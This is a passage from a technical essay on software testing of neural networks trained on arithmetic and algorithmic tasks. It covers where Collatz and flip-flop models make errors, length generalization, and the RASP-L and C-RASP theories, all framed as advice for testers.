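((3/2)^k (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

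The climbing loop repeats once for each factor of 2 in n + 1, so k is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary. In both loops, each additional repetition is half as likely as the last. A random odd number has loop lengths k and k′ with probability 2^−(k + k′).

Charton and Narayanan trained one model for each base from 2 to 57, each on about 300 million odd numbers up to 10¹². Training one model takes about two days at the speed Charton gives for a GPU with 3 GB of memory, which is three minutes per 300,000 examples. On 100,000 random test numbers, the scores ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. Many models had almost the same score. For example, eleven scored 70–71% and eight scored 55–56%.

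To find out why, the researchers sorted the test numbers by their remainder after division by a power of 2, which depends only on their last few binary digits. The base-11 model, which scored 37% overall, got at least 96.6% right for each of the remainders 1, 9 and 11 modulo 16, but less than 1% right for each of the other five odd remainders. The classes are therefore almost homogeneous, as partition testing requires.

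The last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine both loop lengths. Numbers with remainder 1 or 9 modulo 16 have k = k′ = 1, and those with remainder 11 have k = 2 and k′ = 1. The base-11 model had therefore learned two combinations of loop lengths, which account for 1/4 + 1/8 = 37.5% of odd numbers. Models in all bases learned the combinations in the same order, starting with the shortest loops, which is why so many scores coincide.

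The base-27 model had learned to handle more cases. It could manage up to three halvings if k was 1, up to two if k was 2, and one if k was 3 or 4. These combinations cover 71.9% of odd numbers, and the model scored 71.4%.

### Predicting the wrong answers

Charton and Narayanan also divided each wrong answer by the correct one. In most odd bases, the ratio was exactly a small power of 2, such as 2, 4 or 8, in about 70% of errors. In these cases, the model had done the climbing correctly but stopped halving too soon, because it used the longest halving loop it had learned for that value of k.

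Take n = 128,000,021. One pass through the climbing loop gives

(3 × 128,000,021 + 1)/2 = 192,000,032

Halving then gives 96,000,016, 48,000,008, 24,000,004, 12,000,002 and finally 6,000,001, which is the correct answer. The input has k = 1 and k′ = 5. The base-27 model can handle only three halvings when k is 1, so the rule predicts an answer of 24,000,004, four times the correct value. In base 27, 99% of the answers to inputs of this kind were too large by a factor that was a power of 2.

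A long Collatz step always ends on an odd number, so a tester can check that the output is odd. In base 27, 25,082 of the 100,000 outputs were even, and this check catches 88% of the errors. The rule explains why 25% of the outputs are even. About 21.9% of odd numbers need more halvings than the model has learned, and all its answers to those are even. Another 6.25% have a k above 4, and about half of its answers to those are even.

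The same check is almost useless in even bases. Base 38 had the most even outputs of any even base, but only 843 of its 16,808 errors (about 5%) were even. In bases 24 and 32, all the outputs were odd. An odd number in an even base always ends in an odd digit, and the models learned to end their answers that way. Most of the models still stopped halving too soon, but their answers also differed from the expected multiple by a small odd number. In base 26, the difference was usually 1, 13 or 169. If such a model stopped after three halvings, it might answer 24,000,005 for 128,000,021, which passes the check.

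A metamorphic relation should work in both kinds of base, although Charton and Narayanan did not test one. If k is 1, then 4n + 1 leads to the same result as n but needs two more halvings, because

(3(4n + 1) + 1)/2 = 4 × (3n + 1)/2

The numbers 8,000,001, 32,000,005 and 128,000,021 therefore all lead to 6,000,001. According to the rule, the base-27 model gets the first two right but answers 24,000,004 for 128,000,021, so a tester can detect the fault from the mismatch. An answer of 24,000,005 would work just as well. The relation covers only numbers with k = 1, which are half of all odd numbers, but a tester can apply it repeatedly to produce inputs with longer and longer halving loops.

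Comparing models in different bases would help less for Collatz steps than it does for GCDs. On the same 100,000 numbers, the base-15 and base-17 models were both right on 80,997 and both wrong on 16,955, and only one was right on the remaining 2,048. Both models tend to stop halving at the same point, so many of their shared errors are probably identical. Comparing an odd base with an even one should reveal more, because one model's wrong answers are mostly even and the other's are nearly always odd.

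### The models that score 99.7%

The base-24 model made 243 errors on 100,000 random numbers. Charton's slides on the study, *Mathematical discovery*, report that k was at least 8 in 210 of these errors. The model was wrong on every number with a k of 11 or more.

In base 32, the model got every number with a k of 10 or more wrong, and these made up 212 of its 265 errors. They are exactly the numbers whose last two digits are both 31, the largest digit. They correspond to decimal numbers ending in 99, which a boundary-value test would naturally include. About one random odd number in 512 ends this way, so around 1,500 random tests would give a 95% chance of finding one.

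These errors are hard to spot without a full oracle. In base 24, 84% of the wrong answers were within 1% of the correct value. In Charton and Narayanan's example, the model got the first five and last three digits of a ten-digit answer right. A tester who checked only the approximate size, the last digits and whether the output was odd would have accepted that answer.

The rule about loop lengths also explains less about these models' errors. It predicts which inputs they get wrong, but not how far off they are. Leaving out one pass through the climbing loop would make the output wrong by about a third, while these models are off by less than 1%.

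### Where the Collatz rule stops working

Charton and Narayanan call a wrong answer a hard error when the number's k is larger than any the model has learned. On these numbers, most models use the largest k they have learned and halve once. In base 26, the largest learned k is 6, so if a number has k = 7 and k′ = 1, the model's answer is about two-thirds of the correct one. This pattern accounts for 82% of the hard errors in base 26 and 92% in base 27. These predictions are also approximate, because the answers contain small rounding errors.

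The researchers also trained models on data in which every k from 1 to 16 was equally common. Accuracy fell to about zero in the odd bases and declined somewhat in most even bases. But in bases 24 and 48, accuracy on ordinary random numbers rose from 99.7% and 99.6% to 100.0%.

Even these scores provide little evidence about longer climbing loops. Only one odd number in 65,536 has a k of 17 or more, so a random test of 100,000 numbers contains one or two of them. A tester who wants to know whether the models have learned the general rule would have to construct numbers with k = 17, 18 and so on, which is easy to do by subtracting 1 from any odd multiple of 2^k.

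The rules describe what the models compute, but not how. Charton and Narayanan do not know how the odd-base models recognize binary endings. In an odd base, the last binary digits of a number depend on all of its digits in that base. When they trained separate models to convert numbers from one base to another, nearly all of them failed unless one base was a multiple of the other. Explaining how the odd-base models work would probably require reading the algorithm from their weights.

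### Predicting difficulty before training

Sometimes the intended algorithm and the number base are enough to predict which inputs will be hard. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) studies single Collatz steps, in which the model halves even numbers and replaces odd numbers with 3n + 1. Computing 3n + 1 by hand involves multiplying each digit by 3, adding the incoming carry, and passing a new carry to the left.

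When 3n + 1 is computed in base 6, the carry out of each digit depends only on that digit. In base 8, the digits 2 and 5 can pass on an incoming carry, so a run of them can let the last digit affect the first. For example, in base 8, 3 × 251 + 1 is 774, but 3 × 253 + 1 is 1002.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that models would need fewer examples in bases divisible by 3, where carries never depend on earlier carries. Base-6 models needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy, while base-8 models needed about 6,000. Models in bases 8 and 16 that had slightly too little training data were less accurate on odd numbers with longer runs of digits that pass on a carry. This check was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between bases.

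With 64,000 training numbers, the base-8 models scored 100.0% on 5,000 test numbers. By the 3/N formula, even a test with no errors would allow a failure rate of up to 0.06%, or about 120 of the 200,000 numbers in the range. In this case, a tester could run the model on the whole range.

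## Remembering one bit: scattered errors found by changing the input generator

A few rules account for most of the wrong answers given by the GCD and Collatz models. Nobody has found such rules for transformers that learn a much simpler task, remembering a single bit. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained thousands of transformers on this task. Nearly all made no mistakes on ordinary random tests, but most made occasional errors when the researchers changed how often each instruction appeared.

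### The flip-flop task

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. In the task named after it, the network reads a string of instructions, each followed by a bit. A write instruction (w) stores the bit after it. An ignore instruction (i) does nothing, and the bit after it is only a distraction. After a read instruction (r), the correct bit is the one that followed the most recent w. The string

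w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0

is therefore valid, while

w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0

is not, because the second write replaced the 0 with a 1.

Each string has 512 symbols, made up of 256 instructions, each paired with a bit. The first instruction is a write and the last is a read. Only the network's predictions after reads count. A few lines of code can compute the right answers, so the tester has a full oracle.

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can solve the task exactly for strings of a given length. The first layer marks every bit that comes immediately after a w. The second layer gives marked positions a much higher attention score than unmarked ones, and the score also rises slightly from left to right. The most recent marked bit therefore scores highest, and the head copies it.

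The researchers' standard network, with six layers of eight heads each and 19 million weights, was easily large enough for this solution, so its errors are failures of learning. Other tasks show the same gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with experiments. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. The latter often rest on hand-built solutions that training may never find.

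### Three generators for the same task

The training generator picks ignore 80% of the time and write and read 10% each. Written and ignored bits are random. Every valid string can occur, but long gaps between a read and the last useful instruction are extremely rare. The chance that 100 given instructions in a row are all ignores is

0.8^100 ≈ 2 × 10^−10

or about two in 10 billion. A standard training run used 160,000 strings with about 4.2 million reads, so it almost certainly included no read that came after 100 ignores. The longest gap before any of those reads was probably around 70 ignores.

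Liu and colleagues built two stress tests by changing these percentages. With 98% ignores, the chance of 100 ignores in a row rises to 0.98^100, or about 13%. With 10% ignores, the strings are mostly reads and writes, and the network has to pick the latest of many stored bits.

| | Ordinary test | Sparse test | Dense test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ignores | 80% | 98% | 10% |
| Average number of writes per string | 26 | 3.5 | 115 |
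| Strings tested | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Reads tested | 26,508 | 353,875 | 345,781 |

The string length and the rules stay the same, so a network that had learned the intended algorithm would pass all three tests. About one in five reads in the sparse test follows a gap longer than any the network is likely to have seen in training. Around 590 of the sparse strings should contain the longest possible gap, with one write, 254 ignores and a read. A boundary-value tester could write that string by hand, but the training generator would produce it about once in 10^25 strings.

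The stress tests make rare failures easier to find, but their error rates don't apply to ordinary strings.

### A long tail of errors

Liu and colleagues evaluated 10,625 transformers, including 500 copies of the standard network trained from different seeds. Error rates on the stress tests varied widely from seed to seed. They also rose and fell within a single training run, even while the score on ordinary strings stayed flat. A good result for one version of a network is therefore weak evidence about the next, so a tester has to repeat the stress tests on every new version.

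The researchers call these errors attention glitches. In one standard network they examined more closely, the errors occurred after gaps of many different lengths, so avoiding gaps above some limit would not eliminate them.

An LSTM with one layer and 133,000 weights made no errors on either stress test in any of 100 runs, after one-twentieth as much training as the transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network, an older type that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size.

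Training the transformers on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings was the best remedy. The researchers found no errors in 6 of 25 such runs. Larger networks and more training on ordinary strings helped far less, and changes that reduced errors on sparse strings often increased errors on dense ones. Randomly switching off parts of the input representation during training reduced errors on sparse strings about 100-fold but did not eliminate them.

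For a network trained on the mixture, however, the stress tests are random tests from its own training generators. By the 3/N formula, a network that makes no errors on 100,000 sparse strings could still have an error rate of up to three in 100,000 on such strings. All three generators also use the same percentages throughout a string, so they would almost never produce 100 reads and writes followed by 150 ignores, which combines many outdated bits with a long gap. As with the Neural GPU and long carries, testing whether the extra training data taught the general rule would require strings that the mixture rarely contains, such as ones that switch from dense to sparse halfway through.

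Comparing networks trained from different seeds might also reveal many errors, since the errors vary so much between seeds. But each answer is a single bit, so two networks that are both wrong on an input give the same answer, and the comparison misses the error.

Training and evaluating a standard network took about ten minutes on one GPU. At that rate, all 10,625 networks would take about 74 days.

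### Diluted attention

Liu and colleagues propose two mechanisms for the errors. The first follows from how an attention head turns scores into weights. If position j has score s_j, its weight is e^(s_j) divided by the sum of e^(s_k) over all positions k. Suppose the correct position's score is higher than each of the other T − 1 scores by at most m. Its weight is then at most

1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^−m)

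For a string of 512 symbols, a lead of 6 gives the correct position no more than 44% of the attention, while a lead of 10 can give it 98%. The size of the network's weights limits the lead, so a long enough string dilutes the attention. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified form of attention that depends only on relative position, in which each added symbol reduces the attention on the correct position.

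Dilution alone can't explain the results, because the ordinary, sparse and dense strings all have the same length. Liu and colleagues also point out that the leftover attention is harmless if the network has learned to discard what it picks up from ignored symbols. Otherwise, that attention can carry wrong bits into the answer.

An invented example shows how this could produce scattered errors. Suppose a string has one write, followed by 200 ignores and a read. The head has a lead of 4, so it gives the written bit about 55 (e^4) times as much weight as each ignored bit. The network answers with whichever bit value has more total weight. It is wrong only if at least 128 of the 200 ignored bits differ from the written one, which happens in about one random string in 22,000.

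These errors would look sporadic in a random test, although they follow an exact rule. A tester who knew the rule could cause an error every time by making all 200 ignored bits the opposite of the written bit. The three generators would almost never produce such a string, because they draw the ignored bits at random. The trained transformers are more complicated than this example and may not fail in the same way, but such strings are easy to build and would be worth adding to the tests.

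### Confident attention to the wrong position

Diluted attention is only part of the problem. To sharpen attention, Liu and colleagues added a training penalty for spreading it over many positions, which reduced errors by about a factor of ten. But some of the sharpened networks put nearly all their attention on the wrong write, such as the first one in the string.

A simplified one-layer transformer shows how position can mislead a head. In this network, each symbol's position enters the calculation as a number that grows steadily along the string. When the network reads at position i, the score of an earlier position j includes a term

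a × i × j

where a depends on the learned weights. If a is positive, this term eventually favors recent ignored symbols over a write far back in the string. If a is negative, an old write eventually beats a newer one. Only a = 0 works for strings of every length, and training is unlikely to reach exactly zero. A small error in a may be harmless at 512 symbols and cause failures on longer inputs.

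*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) offers a more general explanation, arguing that transformers with ordinary attention and fixed numerical precision cannot locate the most recent write in strings of unlimited length. This is compatible with the exact two-layer solution because that solution is built for a given length and uses larger attention scores for longer strings.

A tester can infer from these arguments that long gaps and many competing writes are worth trying, but not which strings a particular network will fail on, because that depends on the scores its heads compute. To use the dilution formula, an analyst would have to find the lead in each of the standard network's 48 heads and work out how the later layers combine their outputs.

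Attention patterns can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found networks that gave more attention to an irrelevant symbol than to the correct write but still answered correctly. They had to run the networks on test strings to find individual errors.

### Newer kinds of attention

Later studies have used the same tests to compare new architectures. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, trained four-layer transformers with nine kinds of attention, using four seeds for each. All scored 100% on ordinary strings. The table shows, for each of six of the nine kinds, the percentage of strings with every read correct.

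| Type of attention | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position information | 100 | 99.97 | 0.15 |
| Learned absolute positions | 100 | 90.6 | 27.4 |
| Rotary positions (RoPE) | 100 | 72.8 | 100 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100 | 93.4 | 100 |
| Contextual positions | 100 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Threshold relative attention (TRA) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Either stress test alone would have missed serious failures. The network without position information looks almost perfect on sparse strings but gets nearly every dense string wrong. The network with rotary positions, the usual choice in current language models, has trouble only with sparse strings.

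The percentages in the two columns are hard to compare because a dense string has about 115 reads and a sparse one only three or four. If errors were independent, the 0.15% score on dense strings would correspond to an error rate of about 5.5% per read, and the rotary network's 72.8% on sparse strings to a higher rate, about 9%.

TRA removes every position whose content score is zero or less and measures distance only across the remaining positions. Ignored symbols therefore cannot dilute the attention or increase the distance to the last write. TRA's perfect scores support the idea that leftover attention causes many of the glitches, but they come from only four seeds, and results on this task vary a lot between seeds. Even if half of all seeds produced a faulty network, all four networks would be clean about 6% of the time.

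*PaTH Attention* (2025) introduces attention scores that depend on the symbols between two positions. A one-layer network of this kind made no errors on ordinary or dense strings and got about one read in a million wrong on sparse ones. A test with 353,875 reads, the size of the original sparse test, would have a 30% chance of catching an error that rare. The comparable rotary network got 40.3% of sparse reads wrong, but it also got 6.9% of ordinary reads wrong, so an ordinary random test would have quickly found its errors.

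Results for the same kind of attention can differ sharply between studies. In *PaTH Attention*, a one-layer Forgetting Transformer, which learns how quickly to discount older symbols, got 8.3% of ordinary reads wrong. Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, reports that one-layer Forgetting Transformers succeeded with all 15 seeds, but the strings were shorter, and success meant an error rate of at most 1%, so a network with rare glitches would have passed. The networks' sizes and position information may also have differed.

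Results for rotary positions also conflict. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) found that they worked better on sparse strings than on dense ones, the reverse of what Opper and colleagues found. It also reports that ALiBi, which lowers a position's score in proportion to its distance, solved both versions almost perfectly, but Liu and colleagues still saw errors when they tried it. A tester therefore can't use the type of attention to decide which stress test to skip.

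### A recurrent model with an undo instruction

*The UNDO Flip-Flop* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether a recurrent memory is enough to prevent errors on such tasks, as the LSTM's perfect record might suggest. It used Mamba-2, a more recent architecture that also carries a fixed-size memory along the string. Mamba-2 scored 100% on ordinary flip-flop strings of up to 50 symbols. Zhou then added an undo instruction, which cancels the latest write and restores the bit stored before it. The generator still used 80% ignores, and only 5% of the instructions were undos.

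A two-layer network got 98.55% of these strings completely right. Zhou then built strings no longer than those in training, with 11 writes, 10 undos in a row, some ignores and a read. Accuracy fell to 41.1%, below the 50% that guessing would give. When 5% of instructions are undos, the chance that ten given instructions are all undos is about one in 10 trillion, so random tests would almost certainly not have reached this case.

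According to Zhou, the network fails because it often treats an undo as an instruction to flip the current bit. This gives the right answer when the last two written bits differ, but the wrong one when they are the same. But this can't fully explain the errors. Ten flips return the network to the last bit written, which is correct half the time if the written bits are random, so a network that only flipped bits would score about 50% on these strings, not 41%.

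## Inputs longer than any seen in training

The flip-flop stress tests did not change the length of the strings, but testers can vary length too. If the longest training example has length L, a tester can treat L as a boundary value, even though the intended algorithm does not change there. For example, long addition works the same way for 41 digits as for 40. The basic experiment is to train a network on examples of every length up to L, then test it at L, L + 1, 2L and beyond. An answer usually counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

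Networks differ in how far beyond their training lengths they keep working. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, transformers trained on addition in its ordinary format did no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training. Transformers trained to count from one number to another, in sequences of up to 60 numbers, still counted almost perfectly in sequences of 150. Other networks fail between these extremes, so testing only at length L + 1 can miss failures on longer inputs.

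A network can also fail on inputs shorter than L. The same paper mentions that Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to add using short sums and a few long ones, and that these networks failed at lengths in between.

### Three causes of failure

One reason a network can fail on longer inputs is that it never trained on the later positions. With learned absolute positions, a transformer adds a separate learned vector to the symbol's embedding at each position. If no training example reaches position 101, training never produces a useful vector for it. The usual remedy is to shift training examples to random places in the input window, so that every position gets some training. A tester can check for this cause by placing short inputs at late positions.

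A network can also fail on longer inputs because it has learned a rule that holds only for short ones. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The hundreds digit of such a sum is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 otherwise. A network that learns this rule gets the hundreds digit right on every training sum, but it will write 0 instead of 5 in the hundreds place of 241 + 320.

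Finally, a network may have learned the right rule but occasionally slip when carrying it out. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, the network gets all n steps right with probability

(1 − ε)^n

The best adder that Zhou and colleagues trained on sums of up to 40 digits got just over 98% of 100-digit sums right, or about one wrong digit in 5,000. At that rate, it would get 82% of 1,000-digit sums and 13% of 10,000-digit sums right. The errors do look like isolated slips, since more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, excluding two runs that failed almost completely, and the errors were spread over all positions.

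These causes can be hard to tell apart. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained several kinds of network to perform single steps of binary multiplication on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The transformers and a Mamba network got every training step right, but their accuracy fell to zero when they repeated the step to multiply longer numbers.

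Wei concludes that these networks cannot repeat the learned step stably. But all of them rounded their results to whole numbers after each step, which removes small errors before they build up. Wei also notes that the transformers' attention patterns depend on the size of the input, so the learned step itself may be wrong for larger inputs. Measuring the accuracy of single steps on longer numbers would show whether it is.

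### A conjecture about which tasks fail

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot run a loop for as long as an input requires. RASP is a programming language designed around this limit, with no loops and with each line corresponding to an operation that a transformer layer can perform. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* introduced a restricted version, RASP-L. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move one position to the left or right, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

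According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs. For example, networks trained to count using inputs of a single length did not generalize at all.

A short RASP-L program can copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice. After writing a symbol, the program finds it in the original string and writes the symbol that follows. Transformers trained on such strings of up to 40 symbols copied 50-symbol strings perfectly. If the string contains only the symbols a and b, this method fails because a occurs in many places, sometimes followed by a and sometimes by b. The program would have to keep track of its exact position, which RASP-L does not allow. Transformers trained on these strings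 failed on longer ones.

The paper tested seven tasks. Transformers generalized on the four with short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying without repeats. They failed on addition, copying with repeats, and parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

Addition in its usual format is difficult for two reasons. The program must match up digits that are far apart, and it must write the leading digit before it has worked out the carries. The researchers put a marker in front of each digit to show its column and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became

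a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9

The program can now find the two digits of a column by looking for their marker. It can also use the previous column's two digits and the answer digit it has just written to tell whether that column produced a carry. Longer runs of carries therefore don't require a more complicated program. Once the training sums went beyond 40 digits, the network in most of the 20 training runs correctly answered 50-digit sums with the longest possible run of carries.

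The conjecture also correctly predicted a case where writing out intermediate steps, which often makes a task easier for transformers, would make them generalize worse. The task was to find the most common symbol, and the steps that the researchers chose needed a more complicated program than the task itself.

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so failing to find a short program for a task does not prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that even when a short program exists, a large transformer will not necessarily learn the task easily, because it starts out with a chaotic mixture of many computations.

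Some evidence supports this doubt. Reversed addition has a shorter program and trained faster in the RASP-L experiments. But when Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, the models that wrote their answers in the ordinary order learned faster. They did not test longer numbers, so their result contradicts only the prediction about training speed.

### A theorem about an idealized learner

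Huang, Yang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), using a more precisely defined language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program works mainly by counting. At each position, it can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add or subtract such counts, and compare them. To check whether a string contains "ab", for example, it counts each "b" that comes right after an "a" and tests whether the count is at least 1. The version used for most of their results can also look a fixed distance back and use repeating position patterns, such as odd and even.

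The theorem describes an idealized way of learning a task f. For each n, the learner takes all transformers that can read up to n symbols and that solve f on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and picks the simplest or one very nearly as simple. The measure of simplicity penalizes layers, attention heads, large weights, numerical precision, and attention that depends on the distance between two positions. If f has a C-RASP program, then for every n above some fixed length N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols.

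In the proof, the penalty keeps the chosen transformers simple enough that together they can use only a finite number of algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so once n/2 exceeds the length of the longest of these inputs, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training differs from this procedure in several ways:

- The learner fits every input up to half the maximum length. There are about 2 × 10^15 strings of two symbols with up to 50 symbols, far more than any training set contains.
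- It finds a nearly optimal network directly, whereas real training adjusts the weights step by step and may never get there.
- The theorem does not say how large N₀ is, so it gives no guarantee for any particular length.
- The transformers in the theorem multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. This prevents the dilution that may cause flip-flop errors, because a fixed lead in the scores becomes more valuable as the input gets longer. Standard transformers do not do this.

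Huang and colleagues also prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program. Suppose we split an input of 2N symbols in half. If a task has a C-RASP program, the computation on the second half needs only about C log N bits of information about the first half, where C does not depend on N. Copying a random string of N bits requires all N bits, which exceeds C log N once N is large enough, so copying has no C-RASP program. Adding two n-digit numbers has none for the same reason.

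This result shows that no single algorithm of this simple kind works at all lengths, so the networks in the idealized procedure must keep getting more complex as the inputs grow. It does not prove that every transformer will fail on longer sums, and a real network might still handle sums twice as long as those in training.

The theorem may also no longer apply if the task or the network changes. The original theorem assumes a fixed set of symbols, but column markers require a larger set for longer numbers. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) extends the framework to programs that can match symbols from a growing set. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) instead lets the network repeat its layers more often for harder inputs, and reports better results on copying, parity and addition. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome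 Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard tool in this field, but notes that the guarantees still depend on an idealized learner.

### How well the predictions matched experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. They trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. The results for the algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions.

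Someone picking four of the 17 languages at random would have had a one in 2,380 chance of picking exactly the four that failed. But the predictions were not blind, because researchers had already published results for transformers on these languages in 2020. Huang and colleagues also chose the training settings partly by how well the networks did on inputs of length up to 100. Their test inputs were longer, but only three times the training length.

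One of the four languages is a simplified form of the flip-flop task. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) therefore treats the theory as an explanation for flip-flop errors. But those errors occurred on strings no longer than the training strings, and the theory does not predict which strings of such lengths a network will get wrong.

The theory also helps explain why researchers disagree about position information. Some earlier studies found that transformers generalized best without it, while Zhou and colleagues found that a well-designed position scheme was essential for addition. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, transformers without position information succeeded on the tasks whose programs do not use positions, so the best choice depends on the task.

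### Adders with better position information

Zhou and colleagues combined column markers and reversed answers with FIRE, a scheme that adjusts each attention score according to the distance between two positions relative to the length of the input. During training, they also numbered the positions with random gaps to expose the network to large position numbers.

The ten runs behind the best result used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten were perfect on lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums ranged from near zero to more than 98%. Another experiment combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data. Results varied widely between orderings even with the same starting weights. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training, as it did on the flip-flop stress tests.

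*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gave digits in the same column the same position number, so the network does not have to work out which digits belong together. In 653 + 049, for example, the hundreds digits of both numbers and of the answer might get position 6, the tens digits position 7 and the units digits position 8. The table compares the input lengths the two methods reached.

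| Longest sums in training | Zhou and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits |

The comparison favors position coupling even more than the figures indicate. The figures for Zhou and colleagues come from their best runs, while Cho and colleagues required a median accuracy above 95% over eight runs, and their networks could not read sums longer than 200 digits. However, although their networks never trained on 200-digit sums, Cho and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on a separate set of them.

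Cho and colleagues also tested adders whose ordinary position numbers started at a random point, which trains every position. These adders still failed on long sums, so untrained positions cannot be the only cause. With position coupling, a one-layer network was enough, and a six-layer network did slightly worse, perhaps because larger networks can learn more shortcuts.

In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), the same group also trained a transformer to write out intermediate steps. After training on sums of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, it could add up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. Someone has to design the steps and the position numbers by hand, so the method works only for tasks whose structure is already known.

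### Several failures behind one low score

A low score on long inputs can result from several faults. Shintani looked for them by repairing one at a time and checking what still went wrong. The 10,000 two-digit sums used in training include every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so the network had already seen every column addition that three-digit sums require.

The network got 92% of the two-digit sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049 + 007, accuracy fell to 0.08%. A simplified version of position coupling did not help. This does not contradict Cho and colleagues' results, because their training sums had many lengths and Shintani's had only one. Adding sums with extra zeros to the training data raised accuracy on them to 44%, but accuracy in the original format fell to 59%.

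The next fault was the rule for the hundreds digit. Networks trained on both formats still got almost no real three-digit sums right and strongly favored the digit that the carry rule predicts. Training examples aimed at this fault removed the preference, but the same number of ordinary examples did not.

After this repair, the first two digits of the answer were right in 31–69% of cases, depending on the type of sum. But even then, the last two digits were both right less than 10% of the time. Examples that taught the last digits together with the correct first digits raised overall accuracy to 54–70%. In a larger network, nearly all the remaining errors with correct leading digits were in the tens digit. It tended to be too high when the tens column carried into the hundreds and too low when it didn't.

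A final repair raised accuracy from 66% to 82% on the hardest sums, which carry into the thousands. These networks are tiny, and the first one made mistakes even on sums it had trained on, so larger adders may fail in a different order. The method matters more to a tester than the order, because changing only the format, then only the value range, then only the carries shows which change causes a failure. A tester can't learn this from a single score on random three-digit sums.

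### What a tester can get from the theories

A tester can use RASP-L and C-RASP to identify tasks on which a network is more likely to fail at longer lengths, before anyone has trained it. If nobody can find a suitable program for a task, tests just above the training length are a good place to start. If a program exists, failures may appear only at much greater lengths, or not at all. This method needs no computing time, but someone has to write the program or prove that none exists.

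The theories rarely identify which inputs a network will get wrong. They apply to a task and a type of network, so their prediction is the same for all ten of Zhou and colleagues' adders, from the best to the worst. Sometimes a program suggests a class of inputs to test. The program for copying relies on each symbol occurring only once, so strings with repeated symbols are an obvious test. The program for addition in the ordinary order is long because of carries, so sums with long runs of carries are another. The tester still has to run the network on these inputs to find out whether it fails.

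### Whether long random inputs are enough

A random test at a new length establishes no more than one at a length seen in training. Wei also trained a 321-weight cellular automaton, which updates each cell of a grid from its immediate neighbors. It multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error, but the test used only 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. By the usual calculation, 50 correct answers at one length are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6% at that length, and they set no limit on the failure rate at other lengths.

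Random inputs can also stay easy as they get longer. Wei's *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar automaton with 99 weights that learned binary addition from 16-bit numbers. It repeats its update until nothing changes. With million-bit numbers, this took 22 steps for random pairs and 1,000,001 steps for adding 1 to a number that was all 1s, because the carry had to cross the whole sum. The automaton got both kinds of sum right.

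Even testing the longest possible carry covers only one input at one length. For these automata, a tester could also check the learned rule itself. In the multiplication automaton, the intended rule uses only the values 0 to 3, and −1 marks the edge of the grid, so each cell has five possible values. Each update depends on a block of nine cells, so there are at most 5^9, or about two million, different blocks, and a tester could run the network on all of them. If every update were correct, the automaton would follow the intended algorithm at every length, because each step would produce only blocks that the tester had already checked.

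Wei does not report such a check, but it would take very little computing time. The check is possible only because the automaton rounds its values and updates each cell using only nearby cells. In an ordinary transformer, an attention head's output can depend on the whole input, so no similar finite list of cases covers all lengths.

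## Fuzzing neural networks, and whether coverage measures anything

Testers who cannot check every case may still want to know how much of a system their tests have exercised. For ordinary programs, they usually measure code coverage, the share of the code that at least one test has run. Coverage can also guide the search for new tests.

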